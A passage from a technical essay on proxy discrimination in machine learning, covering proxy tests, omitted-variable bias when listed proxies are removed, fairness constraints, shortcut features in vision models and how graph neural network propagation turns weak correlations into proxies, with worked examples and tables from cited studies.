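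The choice of $B$ matters even more. In a Californian census dataset, Sharma set $B$ to 3 and flagged educational attainment as a proxy for "some other race". That group makes up 11.7% of the population, and the cautious estimate of its share among people without a high-school diploma was 29%, just over the threshold of 28%. With $B$ at 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and educational attainment would not have been flagged.

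Regulators haven't settled the question, and Black and colleagues found that firms test for discrimination in widely different ways. Sharma suggests using features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points for $B$. This would make the test consistent with current practice, but it would also build in whatever that practice already allows.

Lenders that only estimate applicants' race will also underestimate how strongly a feature reveals the group. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for every true member of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95% of people belong to the group will then appear to have only 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, which requires a sample with known labels to measure the estimates' error. The correction fails if the feature being tested was also used to make the estimate, as postcode is when a lender estimates race from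 addresses.

### Features that reveal the group only together

Sharma's test covers simple proxies, where one feature reveals the group. (Sharma pairs it with a method for adjusting flagged features so that they reveal less.) Complex proxies can pass every single-feature test, however strict. Imagine 400 loan applicants who differ in whether they rent and whether they have a car loan:

| | Rents | Owns a home |
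|---|---|---|
| Has a car loan | 100 people, all in group B | 100 people, all in group A |
| No car loan | 100 people, all in group A | 100 people, all in group B |

Group A contains half of the renters, half of the owners, half of the people with a car loan and half of those without. Each feature on its own therefore has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the group. Together they determine it exactly, because group A consists of the people who either rent or have a car loan, but not both (a pattern called "exclusive or"). A linear regression of the group on both features would not detect this relationship either, since it only adds up their separate effects.

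Information theorists call information that exists only in a combination of features "synergistic". In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) argue that it arises often in machine learning. They also show that it can occur in a decision, using the example of a company that shows a job advertisement to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of each gender has strong skills, half of each gender sees the advertisement and the demographic parity gap is zero, even though no woman with strong skills sees it.

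Exact cases are probably rare in real data, but approximate ones are easy to imagine. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes an adoption agency that records whether a child is of the same race as each of two prospective parents. The parents are of the same race if the child matches both, and they are a mixed-race couple if the child matches only one. An agency could therefore discriminate against mixed-race couples using two features it has legitimate reasons to record.

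Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began admitting girls. Attendance alone doesn't reveal a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone doesn't either. But everyone above a certain age who attended the school is male. Someone who knows the school's history can combine the two features into a new one, "attended when it was single-sex", and screen that. For most data, nobody has this kind of knowledge. For instance, location data accurate to a metre can distinguish a building's men's toilets from its women's toilets.

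*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a feature as a proxy if learning its value settles a person's group once certain other facts are known. In the German credit data, Sonna and Grastien found that all the single people borrowing to buy a car were men, so among these borrowers, being single implies being male. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so a rule like this may not hold for other borrowers.

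Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, even before counting the values each feature can take. Weerts and colleagues warn that with so many comparisons, some combinations will seem to reveal the group by chance.

### Predicting the group from all the inputs

A better approach is to train a model to predict the group from all the remaining features and see how well it does. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed this, using the balanced error rate, which is the error rate within each group, averaged over the two groups. Random guessing gives a balanced error rate of 0.5. Assigning everyone to the larger group also gives 0.5, though its plain accuracy could be high.

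The balanced error rate has a direct connection to the demographic parity gap. Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B. Anyone could use those decisions to guess the group, by assigning approved applicants to A and rejected ones to B. The guess is wrong for 40% of A and 36% of B, so its balanced error rate is 0.38. In general,

$$\text{parity gap} = 1 - 2 \times \text{balanced error rate}.$$

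Here that gives 0.24, the difference between 60% and 36%. Conversely, the balanced error rate guarantees a limit on the parity gap, which no proxy list does. If the best possible predictor of the group has a balanced error rate of 0.45, no model using the same features can have a parity gap above 10 points, whatever it predicts.

Feldman and colleagues use this connection to test for violations of the 80% rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. If a model breaks the rule and selects a share $\beta$ of the disadvantaged group, one can predict a person's group with a balanced error rate of at most $1/2 - \beta/8$. For $\beta$ of 36%, the limit is 0.455. If even the best predictor has a higher error rate, the model can't be breaking the rule.

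They tried this on three datasets, one from a legal dispute over firefighters' promotions, using three kinds of classifier and many versions of the data altered to hide the group. Only a few models broke the 80% rule on data that had passed the test, and all of them were very close to the limit.

The test is much less useful when few people are selected. If an employer hires 2% of the disadvantaged group, the limit is 0.4975, so the data pass only if the group is almost impossible to guess. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a model can violate the rule even when guessing the group from its decisions gives a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 0.5. For example, if a bank approves one in 1,000 applicants from group A and none from group B, the balanced error rate is 0.4995.

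The guarantee also assumes the best possible predictor, and nobody can be sure of having found it. Weerts and colleagues recommend at least using the same type of model that the company will deploy, so that the test can detect any pattern the deployed model could use. The choice of model can change the result. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) predicted gender from the German credit data with an AUC of 0.71 using a random forest and 0.51 using a neural network. Someone who had tried only the neural network would have concluded that the data held no information about gender. Both figures are rough, though, because the test set had just 100 people.

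### Removing the correlated features

Cornacchia and colleagues also tested how well models could predict gender after correlated features were removed. From the Adult dataset, they removed gender, age, marital status and race, along with every feature whose correlation with any of these was above 0.35. This left six features: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. They then trained models to predict gender from these six and compared them with models trained on the fuller data.

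| Model predicting gender | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.803 |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.801 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.941 | 0.790 |

Removing the features that failed the screen made gender harder to predict, but it remained fairly easy. The random forest's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, compared with 68% for calling everyone male. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that, after the removal, it labelled about 89% of men and 55% of women as male. If a bank approved everyone the model labelled male using only the remaining features, it would have a parity gap of about 34 percentage points.

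Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the remaining predictability to non-linear relationships, but part of it may simply come from occupation, which the screen did not remove. Weerts and colleagues found that occupation's mutual information with sex was almost as high as that of marital status. Correlation is a poor measure for occupation because its values have no natural order. A better screen might have removed occupation and made the remaining features less predictive, so the experiment is stronger evidence about correlation screens than about single-feature screens in general.

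### Recovering the group and using it

These tests measure proxy capacity, which can far exceed proxy use. Before the features were removed, the random forest labelled about 87% of men and 18% of women as male. A model could therefore produce a parity gap of at least 69 points from that data, but the ordinary logistic regression that Kenfack and colleagues trained to predict income on Adult had a gap of 17 points.

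Training does little to make a model use a proxy that doesn't improve its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues add that when training penalises complexity, the model may also use more informative features instead of a proxy.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) analyses a 2023 draft rule in which Colorado's insurance regulator tried to test more closely how features are actually used. An insurer fits a regression twice, once without the protected attribute and once with it. If the coefficient on postcode, for example, shrinks when race is added, postcode had been standing in for race, and the rule treats the change as evidence of possible unfair discrimination. The test takes the outcome into account, but it still examines one coefficient at a time. The coefficients on renting and having a car loan, which together determined the group in the example above, would not change in a regression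 that simply adds their effects.

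## What a model does when a listed proxy is removed

Colorado's draft test relies on a standard result about regression. When a model lacks a feature that helps predict the outcome, features correlated with the missing one take over part of its effect. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. It happens when the law keeps race out of a model, and again when a developer removes postcode because it is on a proxy list.

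Suppose the best linear prediction of an outcome is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and a developer removes $x_1$. Let $\delta$ be the slope of the best straight line for predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$. Then $x_1$ equals $\delta x_2$ plus a remainder that $x_2$ cannot predict. The retrained model loses the remainder but recovers the rest, so the weight on $x_2$ becomes

$$b_2' = b_2 + b_1\delta.$$

If both features have a standard deviation of 1, $\delta$ is their correlation. The weight on $x_2$ stays the same only if the two features are uncorrelated or the removed feature had no weight.

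The formula also applies when race itself is the missing feature. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, distinguish the direct effect of race, which comes from using it as an input, from its proxy effects, which come from other inputs that correlate with it. They found that all the commonly used prediction algorithms in US criminal justice leave out race, and that many also leave out correlates such as employment and education. In New York City's pretrial system, nearly all of these algorithms still had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants. Yang and Dobbie argue that leaving out every correlate is unlikely to work because nearly all the inputs correlate with race.

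### Learning from biased decisions

Suppose a bank trains a linear regression on its loan officers' past decisions, which depended only on the applicant's group. Groups A and B are equally large. The group variable is −1 for A and +1 for B, and the past decision is +1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B. (Adding random noise to the decisions would not change the weights below.) The model uses two features, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first is how common group B is in the applicant's postcode, which correlates at 0.6 with the group variable. The second is the length of gaps in employment, which correlates at 0.5 with the group variable and at 0.3 with the postcode feature.

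If the model could see the group, it would give it a weight of −1 and ignore the other two features. Without it, the weights have to satisfy

$$w_1 + 0.3\,w_2 = -0.6, \qquad 0.3\,w_1 + w_2 = -0.5,$$

which gives −0.49 for postcode and −0.35 for employment gaps. The covariance between the predictions and the group is then $0.6 \times (-0.49) + 0.5 \times (-0.35) = -0.47$. For the past decisions it was −1, so the model reproduces 47% of the difference between the groups.

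When the bank removes postcode, the weight on employment gaps becomes $-0.35 + (-0.49)(0.3) = -0.50$ by the formula above, and the covariance shrinks to −0.25. If the weight had stayed at −0.35, the covariance would have been −0.18, so the change in weight restored about a quarter of postcode's contribution.

The bank could instead keep both features and force the predictions to be uncorrelated with postcode, which is the purpose of a penalty on listed features.

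| Model | Weight on postcode | Weight on employment gaps | Covariance with group | Correlation with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | −0.49 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.69 |
| Postcode removed | none | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Both, predictions uncorrelated with postcode | 0.11 | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

The list helps here, and penalising the proxy helps more than removing it. Neither eliminates the dependence on the group, because employment gaps contain information about the group that postcode doesn't. The remaining correlation of 0.34 is well below the earlier bound of 0.80 for a proxy at 0.6, but only because the bank has just one other feature.

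Removing a proxy has less effect when the model has more features that correlate with the group. Suppose the bank has five features like employment gaps instead of one, each correlated at 0.5 with the group and unrelated to the others within each group. Removing postcode then reduces the size of the covariance only from 0.690 to 0.625.

### When removal widens the gap

In the second example, the outcome is measured fairly but one of the inputs isn't. An employer wants to predict merit, which is equally distributed in the two groups, from a test that understates the merit of group B:

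$$\text{test score} = \text{merit} - 0.5 \times \text{group}.$$

The test score has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates at −0.5 with the group. The other feature is postcode, which again correlates at 0.6 with the group and is unrelated to merit.

A regression on both features gives the test score a weight of 0.82 and postcode a weight of 0.25. Postcode alone can't predict merit, but it gets a positive weight because it helps identify whose test scores are too low. The covariance between predictions and group is $-0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = -0.26$.

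Without postcode, the weight on the test score falls to 0.75 and the covariance grows in size to −0.375. The predictions also get worse, explaining 75% of the variation in merit instead of 82%. Since the groups are equally able, the whole gap is error, and removing the proxy makes it 42% larger. If the model included group membership, it would offset the test's bias exactly, and there would be no gap.

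A penalty would make no difference in this example. The predictions that use both features are already uncorrelated with postcode, because merit is.

Postcode correlates at 0.6 with the group in both examples, so a screen would flag it equally strongly in each. What differs is the sign of its weight. In any linear regression, removing feature $j$ changes the covariance with the group by a known amount:

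$$\text{covariance before} - \text{covariance after} = w_j \times \mathrm{cov}(\tilde{x}_j, \text{group}),$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the part of the feature that the remaining features can't predict. The last term is 0.45 in both examples. In the first, the product is $-0.49 \times 0.45 = -0.22$, so removing postcode takes away a disadvantage for group B. In the second it is $0.25 \times 0.45 = 0.11$, and removing postcode takes away a correction in its favour.

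Real data can contain both problems at once. Yang and Dobbie note that biased policing can inflate a person's criminal record. Prior arrests are then like the test score in the second example, and a model given the neighbourhood could discount them. But if the model is predicting future arrests, the same policing also distorts the outcome, as in the first example.

In Zhao and colleagues' removal test, the equal opportunity gap on the Adult dataset nearly tripled, which shows that removing proxies can make a model less fair on real data too. The test doesn't show why the gap grew, since a model that loses several useful features at once can become less accurate for one group in many ways.

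Economists have tended to conclude that banning inputs is the wrong remedy. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose training a model with group membership included and then averaging it out. They argue that this can eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than an outright restriction on contentious variables. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues go further in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In their model, the best way to regulate private and possibly discriminatory developers is to require them to disclose their algorithms, with no other restriction on training. This approach depends on a regulator who can examine what the developers disclose.

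### Equalising outcomes through irrelevant features

In the last row of the bank's table, the weight on postcode turned positive. The model now gives a small bonus to everyone who lives where group B is common, including members of group A, but not to group B applicants who live elsewhere. A fairness constraint can therefore reverse the direction in which a model uses a proxy.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use group labels during training to equalise outcomes but don't give those labels to the finished model. It simulates 2,000 job candidates, with past hiring decisions based only on work experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained for accuracy therefore hired by experience and chose far more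 men.

Lipton and colleagues then trained a model with a published method that limits the correlation between the group and the predictions. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, but the model achieved this by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old process would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

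Few employers would give a model hair length as an input, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). Even so, the constrained model mostly moved applicants up if those features suggested they were female and down if they suggested they were male. It changed 43 test-set applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women.

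*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how the model reached parity by favouring subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over subfields with more men, such as machine learning. The correction was meant to help women, but it would disadvantage a woman applying to study machine learning.

Lipton and colleagues compared the constrained models with a simple alternative that openly uses the group by setting a different cut-off for each one. The table gives the lower-rated group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity.

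| Dataset | Protected attribute | No constraint | Constrained, group hidden | Accuracy, before and after constraint | Separate cut-offs, same accuracy as constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 31% | 29% | 0.85, 0.85 | 53% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 0.89, 0.89 | 100% |
| Credit default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 0.82, 0.74 | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 0.87, 0.86 | 100% |
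| Customer attrition | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 0.80, 0.79 | 100% |

On two of the five datasets, the constraint moved the ratio slightly further from parity. Lipton and colleagues attribute this partly to the method, which only approximates the constraint. They also prove, more generally, that for given selection rates in the two groups, no model that has to infer the group can be more accurate than the best separate cut-offs for each group. Separate cut-offs also keep applicants within each group in order of predicted merit, which the hair-length model did not.

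### Suppressing one shortcut among several

Computer vision researchers have tested substitution directly, using shortcuts, also called spurious features. These are cues, such as the background of a photograph, that predict the right answer in the training data but may not do so when the model is in use. Because they are proxies for the answer rather than for a protected group, these experiments are evidence about how models shift between features, and only indirectly about discrimination.

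Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that substitution can happen even without omitted-variable bias in the ordinary sense. Their simplest case has a single training example, in which one genuine feature and two spurious ones equal 1, every other feature is 0, and the outcome is 2. Any three weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, so each of the three features gets a weight of 2/3. If one spurious feature is removed, the genuine feature and the remaining spurious one each get a weight of 1. The model relies more on the remaining spurious feature, even though the training data contain no new evidence that it predicts the outcome.

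This version of the problem arises when a model has more adjustable weights than the data can determine, which is common in neural networks. More data should reduce it. In one of Khani and Liang's experiments with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy difference between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. More data doesn't remove omitted-variable bias, because the correlations that cause it are real.

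They also trained a small neural network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict who was wearing lipstick, with hair colour and earrings as spurious features. They measured reliance on earrings as the fall in accuracy when the earrings entry was set to the worst value for each person. With hair colour available, accuracy fell by 15.4 points, from 83.9% to 68.5%. After they removed hair colour, it fell by 16.8 points, from 83.5% to 66.7%. Removing hair colour also lowered ordinary accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick, from 37.0% to 33.3%. These effects are small but larger than the variation across 50 runs.

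Removing a spurious feature often worked as intended. When Khani and Liang removed earrings from the lipstick model, accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for people with earrings but no lipstick, though it fell from 95% to 84% for people with both. They also trained a model to detect toxic comments and masked 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". Among toxic comments, the largest accuracy gap between terms fell from 70 points to 28, and among non-toxic comments it fell from 21 points to 2. Overall accuracy fell by only about one point. The list worked well here partly because the words on it directly caused much of the disparity.

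Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found much larger side effects in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They made composite pictures of city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They then tested four methods that use labels for a shortcut to reduce a model's reliance on it. The table shows the range of accuracy losses across the four methods, in percentage points, on test pictures with misleading cues.

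| Shortcuts labelled for the method | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | up to 9.8 | 13.6 to 36.4 | 25.2 to 58.9 |
| Object only | 19.1 to 60.2 | up to 8.6 | 35.8 to 64.9 |
| Both | 2.2 to 10.9 | 0.3 to 6.9 | up to 45.2 |

Every method given labels for only one shortcut did worse when the other was misleading. But they all did better than ordinary training when both were misleading, so an incomplete list still reduced the worst errors. When both shortcuts were labelled, all three losses shrank, although ordinary accuracy fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

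Li and colleagues read these results as showing that suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on the other. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers another explanation that doesn't require any weight to increase. Suppose a model identifies birds by adding up points for the right answer. The bird contributes 1.5 points, the background 2 and a watermark 1, and a misleading cue subtracts its points. If the background is misleading but the watermark isn't, the total is $1.5 - 2 + 1 = 0.5$ and the model is right. Once the developer neutralises the watermark, the total is −0.5 and the model is wrong, even though the background counts exactly as much as before.

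Alavi proves that removing one shortcut from a logistic regression leaves the weights on the others unchanged if the shortcuts are independent of each other among examples with the same label. The bank's biased decisions meet this condition, since postcode and employment gaps are unrelated within each group. In the linear regression above, removing postcode changed the weight on employment gaps from −0.35 to −0.50. A logistic regression on yes-or-no versions of the features, with the same correlations, would give employment gaps a weight of −1.10 with or without postcode. Critics of proxy lists therefore overstate their case when they say that the other weights must rise. Employment gaps still carry information about the group in either model, and applicants whose postcode used to count in their favour lose that advantage.

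The theory also shows when an incomplete list is enough. Neutralising more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst-off group, and the model classifies every group correctly once the genuine signal outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the bird example, neutralising the background alone would be enough, because the genuine signal (1.5) would outweigh what remains (1).

Alavi tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark:

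| Cue neutralised | Accuracy, only background misleading | Accuracy, only watermark misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Both | at least 98.2% | at least 98.2% | 98.2% |

These side effects are much smaller than those Li and colleagues found, and worst-group accuracy rose at each step, as predicted. The predictions were less exact for a neural network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs. Neutralising cues also lowered accuracy for some groups that it should not have affected, because the network had learned little about the animals themselves and relied on the cues to classify difficult pictures correctly.

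Adding a shortcut also seems to make a model rely less on an existing one. *MiMu* (2025), which tested image transformers, found that adding a watermark to training pictures made a model rely less on the background. There is less evidence for large language models. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how coexisting shortcuts affect each other as a question for future research.

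### Tracing the substitution in small models

Defenders of proxy lists can reply that the effects of removing a proxy are predictable in a small model. A lender with a ten-feature linear scorecard can calculate every new weight before removing anything, and can use the formula for the change in covariance to check whether the removal will help the disadvantaged group. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson's *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines proxy use for linear regression and provides algorithms to find it. The algorithms search for parts of a model that are closely correlated with the protected attribute and influence the model's output, so a part can be a proxy even if no single feature is.

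This is a good reply for models of that kind, but it depends heavily on domain knowledge. The calculation can show that removing postcode will move the covariance from −0.26 to −0.375, but to recognise the removal as a mistake, someone has to know that the test is biased and the outcome isn't. The lender also needs group labels for a sample of applicants.

Substitution is harder to trace when many features carry the same information. In one experiment, Alavi put eight artificial cues into the cat and dog pictures and randomised them one at a time to see whether the network's answers changed. In three of five runs, this test detected none of the cues, because whenever one changed, the other seven were enough to keep the answer the same. A test that measured changes in the network's score, instead of its final answer, detected all eight. Lenders' drop-one analysis has the same weakness as the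 first test.

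## How graph neural networks turn harmless features into proxies

In the models described so far, training changed how much each feature counted but left the features the same. A graph neural network also changes the features. It works on a graph in which each person is a node and lines connect people who are linked, such as friends or customers who pay each other. Before predicting, a typical network replaces each person's features with an average over that person and their connections. Researchers call this step feature propagation or message passing. Each layer usually repeats it, so a two-layer network also uses the features of friends of friends.

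People tend to connect with others from their own group, which is called homophily. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured it in *FMP* as the share of connections that join two members of the same group. This share was about 95% in two samples of the Slovak social network Pokec, where the groups are regions, and 72% in a network of NBA players, where the groups are nationalities. Averaging over someone's connections therefore mostly means averaging over their own group.

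### Why averaging strengthens a weak correlation

Suppose two groups are equally large, and a feature averages +0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, with a variance of 1 within each group. The feature's correlation with group membership is 0.10. Cornacchia and colleagues removed features with correlations above 0.35, so they would have kept this one.

Now replace each person's value with the average over 25 connections, all from that person's own group. The individual variation largely cancels out, and its variance falls to 1/25. The group averages stay where they were, so the correlation rises to

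$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1/25}} = 0.45.$$

If only 80% of the connections are in the person's own group, the group averages move closer together, to +0.06 and −0.06, and the correlation is 0.29. The table also shows a second round of averaging, assuming that nobody's friends of friends overlap. In real networks they do overlap, so the second round adds less.

| Connections in own group | Correlation before averaging | After one round | After two rounds |
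|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With $k$ connections, a share $h$ of them in the person's own group, averaging multiplies the difference between the groups by $2h-1$ and the individual spread by $1/\sqrt{k}$. The correlation therefore rises only if

$$(2h-1)^2\,k > 1.$$

Jiang and colleagues prove a similar condition for randomly generated graphs, using an upper bound on the mutual information between the group and the averaged features. They present it as correcting the common belief that any homophily makes things worse. Real networks can easily meet this kind of condition. The basketball players have about 54 connections each (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*), so the left-hand side is about 11.

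The condition is different for networks that add the neighbours' average to a person's own features. For this design, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *FairSIN* that propagation makes the group easier to identify whenever people have more connections inside their group than outside it. In the example, with 60% of connections in the same group, the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.12, whereas plain averaging would leave it unchanged. But at 80% it reaches only 0.15, compared with 0.29 for plain averaging, because the person's own value restores most of the individual variation that averaging removes.

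None of these changes requires training, because the averaging rule is fixed in advance. A feature that is harmless in the data can therefore become a proxy even in an untrained model.

### Ranking features before and after propagation

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used the term "correlation variation" for any change that propagation causes in the correlation between two features. They called it "sensitive attribute leakage" when propagation makes a harmless feature highly correlated with the protected attribute. They studied leakage mainly in the German credit data, with gender as the protected attribute, and in Credit, which covers 30,000 credit card users and has age as the protected attribute. The correlations changed much more on German than on Credit.

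They then tested whether this matters when choosing which features to remove. They ranked the features by correlation with the protected attribute, once using the original values and once the propagated values, and each time masked (hid from the model) the top four. The table gives the resulting gaps on the German dataset, in percentage points. GCN, a graph convolutional network, takes a weighted average of neighbours' values, while GIN, a graph isomorphism network, adds them up.

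| Model | Gap | No masking | Top four before propagation | Top four after propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | Demographic parity | 29.3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| GCN | Demographic parity | 35.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| GIN | Demographic parity | 13.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| No graph | Equal opportunity | 19.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GCN | Equal opportunity | 25.2 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| GIN | Equal opportunity | 9.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

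Using the propagated values gave smaller gaps in every case except GIN's equal opportunity gap. On Credit, the two rankings gave identical results for the GCN and for the model without a graph. Masking hardly helped there, with the GCN's parity gap falling only from 12.9 to 12.0 points.

For the GCN on German, ranking features by their original correlations achieved 88% of the reduction in the parity gap that ranking them by their propagated correlations did. This gives some support to using lists of proxies, but Wang and colleagues computed both rankings from group labels, so the result is little evidence about a list that someone picks by hand. Part of the reduction came from masking gender itself, which the unmasked models had as an input.

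The extra benefit of the propagated ranking is less certain. It also appeared in the model without a graph, where the parity gap fell from 8.3 to 6.6 points, and propagation can't explain a benefit in a model that doesn't propagate anything. The results are also noisy, since the unmasked GCN's parity gap had a standard deviation of 7.3 points over five runs. The experiment clearly shows that propagation changes correlations, but it is weak evidence that accounting for those changes when listing proxies makes the model fairer.

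Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlations on Credit changed slowly because its homophily is higher (96%, against 80% for German). They consider an extreme case in which connected people have the same features, so averaging changes nothing. In the averaging example, more homophily means a larger change, but that example assumes that connected people share only a group and otherwise vary independently. How much propagation matters therefore depends on both how often connected people share a group and how similar they are in other ways.

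### FairVGNN: learning which features to hide

Instead of fixing a ranking, Wang and colleagues' method, FairVGNN, learns which features to mask while the network trains. It has three main parts:

- **Masks.** Each feature has its own probability of being hidden. In every round of training, the method draws ten random masks from these probabilities and produces ten versions of the data.
- **An adversary.** A graph network turns each version into a representation, and a second model tries to guess each person's group from it. The masking probabilities are adjusted until the guesses are close to 50%. Because the adversary sees the features after propagation, it can detect proxies that a screen of the original data would miss. An optional penalty discourages the method from hiding more features than it needs to.
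- **Weight clamping.** The method limits the network's first-layer weights on feature $j$ to at most $\epsilon p_j$ in size, where $p_j$ is the share of masks that kept the feature and $\epsilon$ is a constant. With $\epsilon$ at 1, a feature that survived nine masks out of ten can have weights up to 0.9, and one that survived two can have weights up to 0.2.

The adversary needs group labels for training, but nobody has to name any proxies. These are the results with a GCN, including a third dataset, Bail, which covers 18,876 US defendants and has race as the protected attribute:

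| Dataset | Parity gap, ordinary GCN | Parity gap, FairVGNN | Accuracy, ordinary GCN | Accuracy, FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.2 | 1.7 | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| Credit | 12.9 | 5.0 | 73.7% | 78.0% |
| Bail | 7.4 | 6.5 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

FairVGNN seems to have closed the parity gaps on German and Credit largely by approving nearly everyone. In German, 70% of clients are good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time and have no parity gap. In Credit, about 78% of customers don't default, so the same policy would be right about 78% of the time. FairVGNN's accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, are almost exactly what approving everyone would give on both datasets. Its scores still contain information about risk, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71, so a bank could choose a stricter cut-off, but the gap might then be larger.

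Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On German, the parity gap was 0.8 points for the full method in this test, 5.6 without the masks, 3.2 without the clamping and 7.7 without either. The ordinary GCN's gap was 35.2, which suggests that most of the improvement came from training the network against the adversary. On Credit, the gap without masks and clamping was 11.9 points, close to the ordinary GCN's 12.9, so most of the improvement there came from the masks and clamping.

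### Artificial graphs and real networks

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) built the graphs for these three datasets from ordinary tables, not from real social networks. In the German data, it connected two clients if their features were at least 80% as similar as those of the most similar pair. The cut-offs were 70% for Credit and 60% for Bail.

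Qian and colleagues object that such a graph only repeats information already in the features. They compared a neural network that ignores the graph with a GCN on these datasets and on three real networks. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no graph | Accuracy, GCN | Parity gap, no graph | Parity gap, GCN | Equal opportunity gap, no graph | Equal opportunity gap, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
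| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 70.2% | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| NBA | 67.3% | 72.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

On the artificial graphs, propagation raised the parity gap by 7 to 29 points without making predictions meaningfully more accurate. The most dramatic evidence for leakage therefore comes from graphs that a bank with similar data could simply drop. The real networks improved accuracy by three to five points. Their equal opportunity gaps grew by about three points each, but the parity gap rose only slightly on the two Pokec samples and fell on NBA.

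Qian and colleagues also found that the rule for choosing when to stop training can greatly change the results. For one fairness method on the German dataset, three published rules gave parity gaps of 2.6, 5.6 and 8.2 points. That range is wider than the three-point advantage that Wang and colleagues found for ranking features after propagation.

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, tested a real network, Pokec-z, more directly. They trained two neural models to predict people's field of work, without giving either one the region as an input. The models were alike except that only one used propagation. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a logistic regression to predict people's region from its output. Without propagation, the regression assigned everyone to the majority region, including people whose connections were all in the minority region. With propagation,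 it was much more accurate for people whose connections were mostly in the minority region.

Propagation clearly increased proxy capacity here, since it made region much easier to recover. The evidence that it increased proxy use is weaker. The parity gap that Qian and colleagues measured on the same dataset rose by only two points, perhaps because region is a weak predictor of someone's field of work.

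Song and Palanisamy (2024) say in *MAPPING* that cleaning the features is still worthwhile. They generated artificial data with two protected attributes and measured dependence with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when variables are independent.

| Features | Graph | Features' dependence on the groups | Predictions' dependence on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
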